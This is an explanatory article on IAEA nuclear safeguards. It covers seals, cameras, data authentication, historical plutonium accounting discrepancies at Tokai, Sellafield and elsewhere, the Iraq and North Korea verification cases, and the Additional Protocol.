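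The verification budget for 2027 is also €171.4 million. The IAEA first proposed an overall budget that rose with prices, but member states agreed only to keep the amount in euros unchanged, which meant cutting 3.8% a year from the proposal. More material under safeguards normally means more items to sample, so inspectors will have to find savings elsewhere or accept a lower chance of detection at some plants.

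## How seals and cameras cover the time between inspections

Inspectors can avoid much of this measuring if they can show that nobody has touched the material since they last checked it. They call this unbroken record continuity of knowledge. It depends on containment (physical barriers such as walls, tanks and locked doors) and surveillance (observation by inspectors or instruments).

The invented store of 1,000 plutonium cans shows how much work the record can save. Checking the store once meant testing 259 cans. Without a record between visits, inspectors would have to test a new sample every month to meet the one-month detection goal. That comes to 3,108 tests a year, or about 65 eight-hour days at ten minutes a can. If the cans were in ten storage bays, inspectors could instead measure them once and seal the doors. On most later visits, they would only have to check the ten seals.

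The record preserves inspectors' initial findings, including any mistakes. An intact seal shows only that a can's contents have not changed since it was sealed, so it would not reveal a shortage that inspectors had missed. The IAEA sometimes seals material it has not yet measured, to keep it in place until inspectors can measure it.

Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the IAEA may attach seals and set up its own cameras only if the state has agreed to them in its detailed arrangements with the agency (*Containment and Surveillance*, 2021).

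### Seals

A seal joins the movable parts of a container, such as its lid and body, so that opening the container leaves evidence. Seals provide no physical protection, according to the IAEA's 2011 handbook *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment*.

Inspectors have to examine the container and the wire as well as the seal, because an intact seal is poor evidence if nobody has checked the rest. The underside of a heavy cask is hard to reach, so inspectors can fix a seal between the cask and an immovable object to show that the cask has stayed in place, without lifting it to inspect the underside.

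The simplest type of seal is a metal cap that closes over the ends of a wire loop. An inspector removes it at the plant and takes it to Vienna, where staff check its number and markings. These seals are cheap and easy to attach, and in 2011 the IAEA was checking about 20,000 a year. But staff can't check a seal until it reaches Vienna, so the IAEA is gradually introducing a replacement that inspectors can check on site.

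The COBRA seal uses a fibre-optic cable with many strands. Closing the seal cuts some strands at random, and light shone through the cable then forms a unique pattern. Inspectors photograph the pattern when they attach the seal and compare it with a new photograph at a later visit. In an older issue of its Bulletin, the IAEA reported using about 2,000 of these seals a year, typically together with metal ones.

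Metal and COBRA seals can show that someone opened a container between two visits, but not when. An electronic seal uses a battery-powered circuit to monitor a fibre-optic loop and log the time of every opening and closing, so inspectors can look up the camera pictures from the same moment. A broken seal of any type does not show what, if anything, left the container.

Sealing each cask separately is laborious in a store with many casks. The IAEA can instead use laser systems that detect anyone or anything entering a defined area, and by the end of 2024 it had installed them at five facilities in four countries.

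### Cameras and radiation monitors

Cameras work best where little happens, such as above a spent fuel pool. In a busy workshop, an inspector would have to pick out one suspicious movement among many ordinary ones.

The cameras must cover the whole area. The IAEA sets the interval between pictures so that at least two show an item on its way out, because a single picture would not show the direction of movement. If the fastest possible removal took ten minutes, a picture every five minutes would be enough, and the camera would take about 105,000 pictures a year. Software selects the pictures in which something has changed for inspectors to review. By mid-2025 the IAEA had authorised image analysis based on deep learning, a form of AI, at seven Canadian facilities, and it reports that this substantially reduces review time.

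A camera can show a container leaving a building but not what is inside it. Cameras also need light, so the IAEA has developed battery-powered lamps for when a plant's own lighting fails.

Radiation detectors and other sensors record information that cameras cannot. Refuelling a light-water reactor, the most common type of power reactor, can take weeks, and cameras and detectors can record the whole operation without an inspector present. The table describes some of the monitors the IAEA uses at reactors and storage sites.

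| Monitor | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation detectors near the core of a reactor that refuels while running | Fuel entering and leaving the core | How much plutonium the fuel contains |
| Counter on the route to the spent fuel pool | Number of fuel bundles discharged | Whether a bundle stays in the pool afterwards |
| Neutron detector outside the reactor's shielding | The reactor's power level | What material was in the core |
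| Sensors for coolant temperature and flow | Heat produced, and so whether the reactor could have made substantial amounts of undeclared material | Where any such material is now |
| Radiation detectors at a doorway | Nuclear material passing through | Movements through other openings |

Other unattended instruments measure the material itself. The United States has supplied the IAEA with a system for centrifuge plants that measures the enrichment and the mass of uranium-235 in each cylinder of uranium hexafluoride.

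### Protecting the data

A camera may stand for months in a plant that the IAEA does not control, so the agency must be able to tell whether anyone has tampered with it. The housing is built to retain physical or electronic evidence of an attempt to open it. The data is encrypted so that only authorised IAEA staff can read it. Authentication shows that a picture came from a particular camera and that nobody has altered it since.

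Newer cameras use public-key cryptography to sign each picture. The camera calculates a digital signature with a secret key kept in an electronically sealed core. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but cannot use that key to forge one for a different picture. Changing even one pixel would invalidate the signature.

The IAEA can therefore share a camera with a plant operator, or with a regional authority such as Euratom, without having to trust the other party. If both parties used the same secret key, either could forge a picture. Public-key cryptography lets the operator receive and check the pictures without being able to forge them. Outsiders can also install or replace other parts of the camera without opening the core. The IAEA authorises equipment for each kind of shared use, and the parties agree on procedures that keep the IAEA's conclusions independent.

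A valid signature doesn't show that the camera had a clear view, and it is worthless if someone has obtained the secret key. The IAEA therefore has its equipment examined for weaknesses before using it. If someone compromises a security-critical component, the agency can no longer use that equipment's data as independent evidence.

Many devices send their data to Vienna or to a regional office, so inspectors don't have to travel to collect it. They also send data on their own condition, so technicians can often repair a fault before it causes a gap. The device keeps a copy of its data, so a lost connection can delay the data without destroying it. In Ukraine, where the war has restricted inspectors' access to some facilities, the IAEA reported that monitoring equipment and remote data collection had been vital to maintaining continuity of knowledge.

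### The number of devices

In 2023, IAEA inspectors verified 26,000 seals. The agency maintained 1,376 cameras, used 1,056 systems that measure nuclear material without destroying a sample, and monitored 165 facilities remotely. In 2025 it had about as many cameras and verified slightly fewer seals. An older IAEA Bulletin reported 400 radiation and other sensors.

Remote monitoring has spread since 2018, when the IAEA used it at 137 facilities. The agency now has fewer cameras than the 1,563 it had then, but its coverage is not necessarily poorer, because one newer camera can record four different views and replace several older ones.

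For the year to June 2025, the IAEA reported reliability above 99.9% for its cameras, sensors and electronic seals. The IAEA calculates this figure by comparing the number of failures with the number of times it used a system, so the figure does not show how long each failure lasted.

The equipment saves inspectors' time but is expensive. The items on the IAEA's register of safeguards equipment, which also includes laboratory instruments and computers, cost more than €259 million in total, about one and a half times the agency's verification budget for 2026. The agency expects replacements from the late 2020s onward to cost more than member states have contributed for them in the past.

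### What happens after a gap

A gap in coverage can begin when a camera loses power or a worker breaks a seal in an emergency. Whoever discovers the problem should normally notify the IAEA by the fastest means available. The IAEA ultimately verifies the material again to determine whether any is missing, since the gap alone does not prove that it is.

If one device leaves a gap, inspectors can look for another record of the same period. Where material is hard to reach, the IAEA normally uses two independent devices, such as a seal and a camera. Suppose each has a 1% chance of leaving a gap during a year. If the failures are independent, the chance that both leave one is 0.01%. It would be much higher if a single power cut could stop both devices, so the agency chooses pairs that do not share a cause of failure.

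If no second record exists, the amount of rechecking depends on how much material the failed device covered. In the invented store, one broken seal would leave 100 cans in doubt. The other nine bays would still be sealed, so any missing plutonium must have come from this one. The sampling formula gives 26 cans for a 95% chance of detection, and checking them would take a little over four hours. If a single camera were the only record for the whole store, its failure would mean repeating the full sample, about ten times as much work. In both cases, inspectors would also need some more accurate measurements to look for partial and bias defects.

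Spent fuel in dry storage is much harder to check again. The casks have thick walls and bolted or welded lids, and opening one may mean moving it to a pool or a shielded room. The IAEA recently approved a dual system of containment and surveillance for a dry storage facility in Brazil.

New measurements show what is present now but not what happened during the gap. If the cans in the open bay are all there and their contents match the records, the inspectors can reseal the door and rely on the new results. But if the staff had blended the powder from those cans with other material and sent part of it to production, the cans that the inspectors originally measured would no longer exist as separate items. The inspectors would need the operator's own records of the blending to work out what should remain, and the result would carry the measurement errors of a bulk plant.

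Because the IAEA lost its monitoring in Iran, it could not give the size, composition or location of the country's enriched uranium stock, according to the Daily Herald's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities*.

Inspectors can also lose knowledge of nuclear material in a country that cooperates with them. In March 2011, an accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi power station melted the fuel in three reactors. Each fuel assembly had been an item with its own number and recorded weight. Much of the fuel is now debris, mixed with steel and concrete, in places too radioactive for people to enter. The operator recovered less than a gram of the estimated 880 tonnes of debris in each of two trial removals, in November 2024 and April 2025.

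The fuel in a fourth reactor's storage pool remained in whole assemblies. Workers had removed all 1,535 by the end of 2014, so inspectors could again identify and check each one. They cannot count the debris this way, and its composition is so uneven that a small sample may not represent the rest. Cameras and radiation detectors around the buildings could show whether material leaves, but not how much plutonium is inside. In 2025, a task force of the IAEA and Japan was still working on how to verify the site long term. The IAEA was also reviewing draft guidelines for safeguards at plants that have had accidents.

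Spent fuel will also be hard to remeasure once it is buried deep underground. In Finland, the operator plans to put the fuel in canisters and place them in an underground repository. The IAEA and the European Commission have built a prototype system that compares the operator's declarations with the monitoring data almost as soon as they arrive. Such a system can confirm that the records are complete and agree before the operator takes an irreversible step, such as welding a canister shut. If a camera has failed, inspectors can find out while they can still reach the fuel.

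## Plants whose accounts did not balance

Seals can show that nobody has opened a can of plutonium, but they don't help measure powder stuck inside processing equipment. Plants that process loose material have reported differences of many significant quantities between their recorded and measured inventories, and some of these differences took years to explain. In the cases below, no investigation proved that anyone had diverted material, but several could not rule out diversion.

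| Plant | Difference | How it came to light | Explanation offered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium fuel plant, Tokai, Japan | About 69 kg of plutonium by 1994 | Growing MUF, which a campaign group made public | Powder stuck in equipment | Below 10 kg by November 1996 |
| Reprocessing plant, Tokai | 206 kg of plutonium, 1977–2002 | Reactors' calculations compared with the plant's measurements | Unmeasured waste and radioactive decay | Revised to 59 kg in April 2003 |
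| Thorp reprocessing plant, Sellafield, Britain | 160–190 kg of plutonium | The same kind of comparison | Broken pipe | Leak found in April 2005, at least eight months after it began |
| Sellafield site | 29.6 kg of plutonium | Audit published in February 2005 | Operator denied that any material had left | Stood as a published MUF |
| Cadarache, France | An "unacceptable" MUF of plutonium | Yearly inventory check in 2002 | Measurement differences and old, poorly described material | Euratom accepted the explanation in 2004 |
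| NUMEC plant, Apollo, United States | About 100 kg of highly enriched uranium | Government check in 1965 | Disputed | Never resolved |

### Powder in the glove boxes

The Plutonium Fuel Production Facility at Tokai made reactor fuel from mixed plutonium and uranium oxides. Soon after it opened in 1988, the operators noticed that an unusual amount of powder stayed in the equipment after they had emptied it for the physical inventory. This material, called residual holdup, clings to surfaces and collects in cracks, corners and pores. It can build up from year to year, so MUF can keep growing even if the operator weighs everything correctly.

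Staff did the work through gloves built into sealed chambers called glove boxes. The plant's operator, the government-funded company PNC, worked with the Los Alamos laboratory on an instrument that could estimate the plutonium in a glove box without opening it. According to Lyman, the estimates had an overall uncertainty of about 15%.

By 1994 the plant could not account for about 69 kg of plutonium, almost nine significant quantities. If all of it was in the glove boxes, a measurement uncertainty of 15% meant the amount was known only to within about 10 kg. To detect a loss of 8 kg reliably, the operator would have had to measure the holdup to within about 3.5%. The IAEA therefore wanted PNC to cut the glove boxes open, take out the powder and have it analysed, but PNC resisted.

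The dispute became public in 1994, when the Nuclear Control Institute, which had published Miller's paper on Rokkasho, disclosed the shortfall. The Independent's *Japan's missing plutonium* reported that the group had asked the US State Department to seek the plant's closure. Japanese officials confirmed on 10 May that the plutonium had collected as dust in 17 glove boxes. WISE's *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994) quoted a PNC spokesman: "We never expected so much plutonium would remain stuck in the production line."

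At the time, Japan was pressing North Korea to account for its plutonium. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan Seeks To Dispel Any Notion Of Plutonium Discrepancy*, the Japanese critic Dr. Takagi said that diversion was unlikely but that other countries might suspect it if the IAEA couldn't locate the material. A document the IAEA circulated that year repeated claims that the 70 kg was "undeclared". That was a misunderstanding of MUF, because material has to be recorded in the books before it can show up as missing.

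PNC eventually shut the plant, recovered the powder and replaced the old glove boxes, for about $100 million. In November 1996 it announced that MUF was below 10 kg. Recovering the powder improved the accounts more than a slightly better instrument would have, since a 15% error on 10 kg is only 1.5 kg. It also gave good evidence that most of the plutonium had never left the building, although the remainder could still have exceeded one significant quantity.

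### Scrap that resisted measurement

Decades of fuel research and production at Tokai also left a stock of scrap. Lyman cites mid-1990s press reports that the scrap contained 100 to 150 kg of plutonium. The books listed this material, but inspectors could not measure much of it well enough to confirm the figure.

Los Alamos had developed a neutron counter for plutonium scrap that worked well when the scrap was clean, but much of Tokai's scrap contained moisture or other impurities. Alpha particles from the plutonium strike light elements in these impurities and release extra neutrons, which distort the measurement. For heavily contaminated scrap, the uncertainty was between 10 and 50%, compared with the IAEA's standard of 4%. At 10%, the smallest loss that inspectors could reliably detect from a stock of 150 kg was about 49 kg, or six significant quantities.

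The IAEA wanted PNC to purify the scrap chemically, so that a small sample would represent the whole. It took them until 1998 to agree formally on a five-year programme to make the scrap more uniform. Seven years later, Lyman could find no public account of the programme's results.

### The 206 kg at Tokai's reprocessing plant

On 28 January 2003, Japan's government announced a much larger difference, 206 kg of plutonium, at the neighbouring reprocessing plant. This was about 3% of the roughly 6.9 tonnes the plant had extracted since it began operating in 1977. The Japan Times' *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short* (2003) reported that the science ministry denied that anyone could have illicitly removed plutonium.

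The 206 kg was a shipper/receiver difference, the cumulative gap between what the power stations calculated and what the plant measured, rather than MUF. A 3% overestimate by the power stations would have produced a difference of about this size with nothing missing.

The ministry published a breakdown on 1 April in 東海再処理施設における計量管理の改善状況 ("Improvements in material accounting at the Tokai reprocessing facility", 2003). A working group of the government, the operator and the IAEA had accounted for 147 kg.

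| Explanation | Plutonium (kg) |
|---|---|
| Washed from a filter into the liquid waste without passing the measuring tank | 106 |
| Radioactive decay between leaving the reactor and measurement | 29 |
| Stuck to pieces of the fuel's metal cladding | 12 |
| Remaining difference | 59 |
| **Total** | **206** |

The largest item came from the layout of the pipes. The plant cut up the fuel, dissolved it, filtered the solution and only then measured the plutonium in a tank. Undissolved particles stayed on the filter, and when staff washed it, the washings went straight to the waste tanks. Analysts found 94 kg of plutonium in those tanks. Another 17 kg had already gone to the plant that turns liquid waste into glass, for a total of about 110 kg. About 4 kg of this had passed through the measuring tank and was already in the accounts, so the waste explained 106 kg of the difference.

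The 29 kg was plutonium that had decayed into americium while the fuel was in storage. The operator had excluded such decay from the difference since 1994 but had never calculated it for earlier years. For the cladding, it used a neutron monitor developed with Los Alamos.

The remaining 59 kg was about 0.9% of the plutonium processed, which the ministry considered reasonable given the errors in measurement and calculation. It reported that the IAEA had confirmed the corrected figures. The agency's Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, said he remained confident that nobody had diverted material from the plant, according to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*. The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003) quoted the ministry as saying there was "no fear that plutonium was lost".

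Lyman doubted that anyone could derive such precise figures from materials so hard to measure. The ministry explained how it had reached them but gave no margins of error. Even a 10% error in the 94 kg figure would exceed one significant quantity. The breakdown is therefore good evidence that waste explains much of the difference, but it doesn't reliably account for the last few kilograms.

The IAEA had inspected the plant since 1977, but it and Japan agreed to random sampling of the old liquid waste only in 1996. The ministry acknowledged that the correction had taken too long and promised to respond faster to such problems.

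Japan's annual plutonium figures for 2004 were still hard to interpret. *Data: Japan's Separated Plutonium Inventory*, by the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, a Japanese campaign group, examines these figures. Reductions of 4 kg at the reprocessing plant and 9 kg at the fuel plant were listed under "internal processes". This category included transfers to waste, so a reader couldn't tell how much was MUF. The operator supplied a breakdown after a member of parliament asked for one.

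### Eight months of leaking at Thorp

At Thorp, the same comparison between reactor calculations and plant measurements led staff to the leak. The feed pipe to one of the plant's two measuring tanks had broken, and solution ran onto the floor of a cell that workers did not enter. The most likely cause was metal fatigue, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Culture clubbed*. The tank swayed whenever its contents were stirred, and a modification around 1997 did not allow properly for the strain on the pipework.

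A US Department of Energy (DOE) bulletin, *Significant Radioactive Leak at Sellafield due to Operational Complacency* (2005), says that the leak may have begun in July 2004 and that the main break came around 15 January 2005. A camera inspection found the solution on 20 April. By then 83,000 litres had escaped, 3.5 times the capacity of the tank it should have entered, according to *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector*, Engineering X's case study of the accident.

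Lyman's figure of 190 kg of plutonium was an early estimate. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's nuclear safety regulator at the time, later put the loss at about 160 kg of plutonium and 22 tonnes of uranium, according to World Nuclear News' *Thorp report calls for sustained excellence*. Either plutonium figure is at least 20 significant quantities.

The safeguards staff noticed an abnormal shipper/receiver difference in March 2005, before the safety instruments, several of which were not working properly, had led anyone to recognise a leak. The difference for August 2004 had already been 0.59%, outside the normal range of ±0.45%, according to Nuclear Engineering International's report on the operator's board of inquiry. The operator took more than a month after the first clear signals to shut the plant down. *Leak of Radioactive Liquor in the Feed Clarification Cell at BNG THORP*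 (2005), a critical review for Greenpeace International, says that the operator had also not investigated known discrepancies in the accounts.

The board found a "new plant" culture in which staff did not expect Thorp to leak. That may help explain why they did not act on a difference only slightly outside the normal range, since reactor calculations always contain some error. According to the environmental organisation Bellona (2024), the operator called the accident regrettable, admitted mistakes, and changed its training and its response to alarms. Its review also recommended a system for tracking nuclear material that would promptly reveal a leak or material sent to the wrong place. A court fined the operator £500,000, and the regulator allowed a restart in January 2007.

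Euratom's performance is more worrying for safeguards. It was supposed to detect the diversion of 8 kg within a month, and Lyman says it apparently had its own access to process data, on which it ran statistical tests. He found no indication that its inspectors had noticed the loss before the operator did, even though nobody had tried to hide the leak or falsify a measurement. But the solution never left the building, so the accident did not test the cameras and radiation detectors that monitor the exits.

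### Sellafield's 29.6 kg and the finding at Cadarache

On 17 February 2005, while the undiscovered leak continued, an audit of the whole Sellafield site reported a plutonium MUF of 29.6 kg. BNFL said this did not mean that any material had left its plants, and described Thorp's statistical systems as "the most advanced in the world".

The leak undermined the boast about Thorp's systems, but BNFL had a reasonable case about the 29.6 kg. At the IAEA's standard uncertainty of 1% for reprocessing, 29.6 kg would reach the usual alarm threshold only if less than about 1.8 tonnes of plutonium had passed through the plant. Roughly 250 tonnes of fuel would contain that much plutonium if the proportion were the same as in the leaked solution, and Thorp was built to handle several times that much fuel in a year. So a MUF of this size could easily be measurement error, although it could also hide a real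 loss.

Euratom did treat a shortfall as serious at Cadarache, a plant in southern France run by the nuclear company Cogema. Its report for 2002 described "an unacceptable amount" of plutonium unaccounted for, and its next report repeated the finding. Later explanations cited differences between the inspectors' and the operator's measurements, and old material with poor records. By September 2004 Euratom had accepted Cogema's account. Lyman asks why the problem had not appeared before 2002 if old material was the cause. One possible answer is that old items keep their recorded weights until somebody measures them again, so an error can stay in the records for decades.

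### The American record

The NUMEC plant at Apollo, Pennsylvania, processed highly enriched uranium for the US government. In 1965 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated the industry, found about 100 kg missing beyond the losses it could explain. That is more than three significant quantities by the IAEA's present measure. Some American officials suspected that the uranium had gone to Israel. The company's president, Zalman Shapiro, denied any diversion, and prosecutors never charged him.

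Congress's auditors reviewed the case in a 1978 report subtitled "13 Years of Contradiction and Confusion". They could not say whether material had been diverted, and they criticised the federal investigations as limited and uncoordinated. By then, investigators could no longer measure what the plant had held in 1965.

The weapons programme had far larger differences. In a 1996 history of its plutonium, the Department of Energy put the cumulative gap between its books and its inventories since 1944 at about 2.8 tonnes, or about 2.5% of the roughly 111 tonnes the government had produced or acquired. This is close to the original 3% at Tokai, although Tokai's figure compares measurements with reactor calculations. The department attributed the gap largely to the same causes as elsewhere, including poor early measurements, holdup and waste. But 2.8 tonnes is 350 significant quantities, and nobody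 can now check most of the early measurements.

### Which explanations can be checked

Explanations are most convincing when somebody found the material. PNC recovered plutonium from its glove boxes, and a camera showed Thorp's solution on the floor. Where investigators only corrected the figures, as with part of Tokai's 206 kg, outsiders have to trust the corrections. When Japan's science ministry ruled out diversion at Tokai, it cited the accounts along with cameras and seals, inspections, checks of the plant's design and visits to look for undeclared activities.

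Lyman blames the slow pace on the IAEA, which he says was reluctant to treat unresolved discrepancies as violations of safeguards agreements. Cost must also have mattered, because measuring holdup properly can require an operator to stop production and dismantle equipment. An operator has little reason to do this while it believes it already knows where the material is. PNC's belief was mostly right, but waiting can make a later check harder. By the time Japan corrected Tokai's accounts, some of the plutonium in the liquid waste had already been sent for conversion to glass.

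Staff can also be slow to act on a discrepancy because there is usually an innocent explanation. At Thorp they would have been right to assume that nobody was stealing plutonium, but they still needed to find out where the missing plutonium was.

### Rokkasho, still unfinished

Japan's science ministry promised to use the lessons from Tokai in safeguarding Rokkasho, which has yet to begin commercial operation. In January 2026, Jiji Press reported in 柏崎刈羽、今月20日にも再稼働 ("Kashiwazaki-Kariwa may restart as early as the 20th") that Rokkasho was due for completion in the fiscal year ending in March 2027, after 27 postponements. *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain*, a Japan Times article that nuclear-news reposted in September 2026, said Japan's reprocessing policy lacked a clear path forward. JAIF, the Japanese nuclear industry's association, reports that Japan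 recovered no additional plutonium by reprocessing in 2025.

Engineers began developing Rokkasho's safeguards in the early 1990s, early enough to build in equipment that older plants had to add later. Some instruments monitor the solution in the plant's tanks, and others measure the plutonium left in drums of cladding, a quantity that Tokai had underestimated. The design also includes near-real-time accounting.

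Lyman noted in 2005 that no report he had seen on this system claimed it could meet the IAEA's detection goals. Even a small unmeasured stream would matter at Rokkasho's scale. The filter washings at Tokai carried away about 1.5% of the plant's plutonium over 25 years. The same share of the throughput Miller assumed for Rokkasho would be about 115 kg a year.

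## Finding material that was never declared

Safeguards officials call a state's declaration incorrect if it misstates the material it lists, and incomplete if it leaves material out. Accounting tests whether a declaration is correct. If the invented fuel plant declared 1,000 cans of plutonium and kept another 100 in a warehouse across town, its books would still balance, because the hidden cans would appear in neither the book inventory nor the physical inventory. Testing more cans would not help, since inspectors draw their sample from the operator's list.

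Transit matching and a reactor's power records can hint at an omission, but only if someone has recorded part of the activity.

INFCIRC/153 always gave the IAEA the right and the duty to ensure that safeguards covered all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, but for two decades the agency mostly checked what states had declared.

### Iraq before and after 1991

Iraq's comprehensive agreement took effect in 1972. Its declared material was mainly at Tuwaitha, a large research centre near Baghdad with two small research reactors whose fuel contained several tens of kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Inspectors came about twice a year, counted the fuel and checked the reactors. They saw only a few of the site's many buildings, because routine inspections were limited to agreed strategic points. In November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, they again found all the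 declared fuel in place.

After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it in April 1991 to disclose all its weapons-usable nuclear material and gave the IAEA much wider powers to search. Iraq at first denied having an enrichment programme. On 28 June, inspectors near Fallujah photographed trucks carrying away large pieces of equipment while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. The equipment came from calutrons, machines that use magnets to separate uranium isotopes. The United States had used them to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb and later abandoned them as inefficient.

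On 7 July, Iraq admitted that it had been working on three enrichment methods. Its main calutron plant, at Tarmiya, could eventually have made roughly 15 kg of highly enriched uranium a year, although it had produced only small amounts of low-enriched uranium by the time of the war. That September, inspectors in Baghdad found documents on weapon design. Iraqi forces then held the inspectors in a car park for four days to stop them from taking papers away.

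Some of the secret work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, where Iraqi scientists irradiated undeclared uranium in one of the safeguarded reactors and separated a few grams of plutonium. In 1995, after a senior official defected, Iraq also disclosed a 1990 plan to extract the highly enriched uranium from its safeguarded fuel and build a weapon within months. The war interrupted the work. Inspectors would have discovered this diversion at their next visit, but visits were about six months apart, so that could have been too late.

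The inspectors had been right that the declared fuel was there, but the IAEA had not looked elsewhere. It allocated inspections by the amount and type of declared material, so a state with a small declared programme received few. It could request a special inspection of an undeclared place, but it had never done so and would have needed evidence to justify the request. It did not buy satellite images, governments did not routinely give it intelligence, and companies that sold Iraq enrichment equipment had no duty to report the sales to the agency.

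Better intelligence might not have been enough. Tarmiya was a large complex in open view, but Western governments did not recognise its purpose until after the war.

In 1992 the IAEA's Board reaffirmed the agency's right to make special inspections. In 1995 it confirmed that safeguards should verify that declarations are complete as well as correct. The General Conference, the annual meeting of all IAEA member states, repeated this principle in a 2024 resolution.

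South Africa was an early test of that principle in a country that cooperated. It signed a comprehensive agreement in 1991, and in 1993 its president revealed that it had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them. Inspectors used years of operating records from its enrichment plants to work out how much uranium the plants should have produced, interviewed staff and visited former weapons sites. They found no sign that the declaration was incomplete. The government had opened its records because it wanted outsiders to believe that the weapons were gone.

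### North Korea's declaration of 1992

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but brought its safeguards agreement into force only in April 1992. In its initial report the following month, it declared about 90 grams of plutonium. It said it had separated all of it in one operation in 1990, from a few damaged fuel rods, at a plant in its main nuclear complex at Yongbyon.

Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste, and wiped dust from the equipment. Laboratories then used two kinds of evidence to test North Korea's account.

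One was the mixture of isotopes. The longer uranium fuel stays in a reactor, the larger the share of plutonium-240 in the plutonium it contains. Reprocessing separates plutonium chemically and doesn't change its isotopes, so the separated plutonium and the traces in the waste should have had the same mixture. The mixtures differed, which meant that some of the waste came from separating plutonium that North Korea had not shown the inspectors.

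The other was the age of the plutonium. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 with a half-life of 14.3 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then shows when the operation took place. Ignoring the much slower decay of the americium, the ratio after *t* years is:

**americium-241 ÷ plutonium-241 = 2^(t/14.3) − 1**

That gives about 5% after one year, 10% after two and 16% after three. The dust contained plutonium of several ages, and the IAEA concluded that North Korea had reprocessed fuel in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

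The analysis could not show how much plutonium was missing. A few particles can reveal an undeclared operation, but the same particles could come from one that produced grams or kilograms. American intelligence estimated that North Korea might have separated enough plutonium for one or two weapons.

The IAEA wanted to examine two sites at Yongbyon that appeared to store reprocessing waste, because the waste might show how much fuel the plant had processed. American satellite images indicated that North Korea had tried to disguise the sites. On 9 February 1993, Director General Hans Blix requested a special inspection of both. North Korea refused, calling them military sites unrelated to its nuclear programme. Blix showed the satellite images to the Board, which called on North Korea to admit the inspectors.

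On 12 March, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty. On 1 April, the Board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement and reported it to the Security Council. In May, the Council adopted a resolution that urged North Korea to comply but imposed no penalty. After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, one day before it would have taken effect. In *Report dated 16 September 1993 by the Director General*, Blix (1993) told the Council about the continuing contacts, but the inspectors still had not seen the two sites.

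The IAEA could also reconstruct the Yongbyon reactor's history by measuring its fuel. If the roughly 8,000 fuel rods had been there since the reactor started in 1986, their radioactivity would match its full operating history. If North Korea had replaced the core in 1989, the rods would show a shorter exposure. The inspectors asked to select rods from known positions and set them aside for later measurement. In May and June 1994, the operator unloaded the fuel quickly without preserving the rods' positions, so the inspectors lost the opportunity. In a report to the General Conference that year, the IAEA still listed inconsistencies between North Korea's initial report and the agency's own findings.

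In October 1994, North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. IAEA inspectors monitored the freeze. The agreement let North Korea postpone a full check of its 1992 declaration until construction of the new reactors was well advanced, but it never got that far.

The agreement collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on enrichment. The IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002) describes how North Korea disabled the seals and cameras that December. The inspectors left at the end of the month. North Korea withdrew from the treaty in January 2003 and tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. The IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2007) repeats that the agency had been "unable to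 draw any conclusions" about the country's nuclear activities since the inspectors left.

The laboratories had found within months that North Korea's declaration was incomplete, while the discrepancies at Tokai took much longer to explain. But further measurement required access, and neither the Board nor the Security Council persuaded North Korea to provide it.

### What the IAEA can say about North Korea now

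Inspectors returned in 2007 to monitor a new shutdown and left for the last time in 2009. The IAEA now follows the programme by comparing satellite images over time and studying what North Korea publishes.

In a report dated 28 August 2026, the IAEA identified a new two-storey building at Yongbyon as the site's second enrichment plant. According to The Straits Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says*, analysts compared state media photographs from Kim Jong Un's visit in June with satellite images from the building's construction. Cascades, or linked groups of centrifuges, were visible on both floors, and the analysts estimated that the building could hold up to 28 cascades. They also saw signs that a new annex at Kangson, an enrichment site near Pyongyang, had begun operating in January.

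By November, Director General Rafael Grossi had reported a further extension at Yongbyon, according to AFP's *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026). Construction had begun in mid-September, and the exterior was complete by late October.

Photographs from inside a hall can show centrifuges that a roof hides from satellites, and satellite images can help locate the hall. But the photographs were propaganda, and the government chose what they showed. The figure of 28 cascades is an estimate of what the building could hold. The IAEA cannot verify how many are running, how much uranium they have enriched or to what level. It also cannot rule out plants elsewhere that nobody has photographed.

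### The Additional Protocol

After the cases of Iraq and North Korea, the IAEA divided its reforms into measures it could take under existing agreements and measures that needed new legal authority. In May 1997 the Board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which covers the second group. A state that accepts the protocol must describe much more than its nuclear material.

| What the state declares | What a comparison might reveal |
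|---|---|
| Research on the fuel cycle, even without nuclear material | Work on a technology with no place in the declared programme |
| A map and description of every building on a nuclear site | Buildings that routine inspectors never enter |
| Manufacture of specialised items, such as centrifuge rotors | More equipment than the declared plants need |
| Capacity and annual output of uranium mines | More uranium than the declared plants use |
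| Exports of specified equipment and materials, every three months | Equipment that the recipient has not declared |
| Plans for the next ten years | Construction that does not fit the plan |

A state must submit its first declaration within 180 days after the protocol enters into force, and update most of it every year. The IAEA can also ask an importing state to confirm an export that another state has reported.

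Inspectors check these declarations through visits called complementary access. The IAEA normally gives at least 24 hours' notice. If its inspectors are already at a nuclear site for an inspection or a design check, it can ask to enter another building there on two hours' notice, or less in exceptional cases. Inspectors can look around, measure radiation and wipe surfaces to collect dust. The state may cover commercially secret or sensitive equipment, as long as the inspectors can still answer the question that prompted the visit.

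The protocol limits where and when inspectors can go, although it is sometimes described as allowing inspections anywhere at any time. At a nuclear site, inspectors can select buildings to check that there is nothing undeclared inside. At most other places, they need a specific question or inconsistency, and the state normally gets a chance to explain it before they come. The IAEA may name any location in the country for sampling, but a state that cannot provide access may offer a neighbouring place or another way of answering the question. The protocol also forbids the agency to verify the expanded declarations mechanically or systematically.

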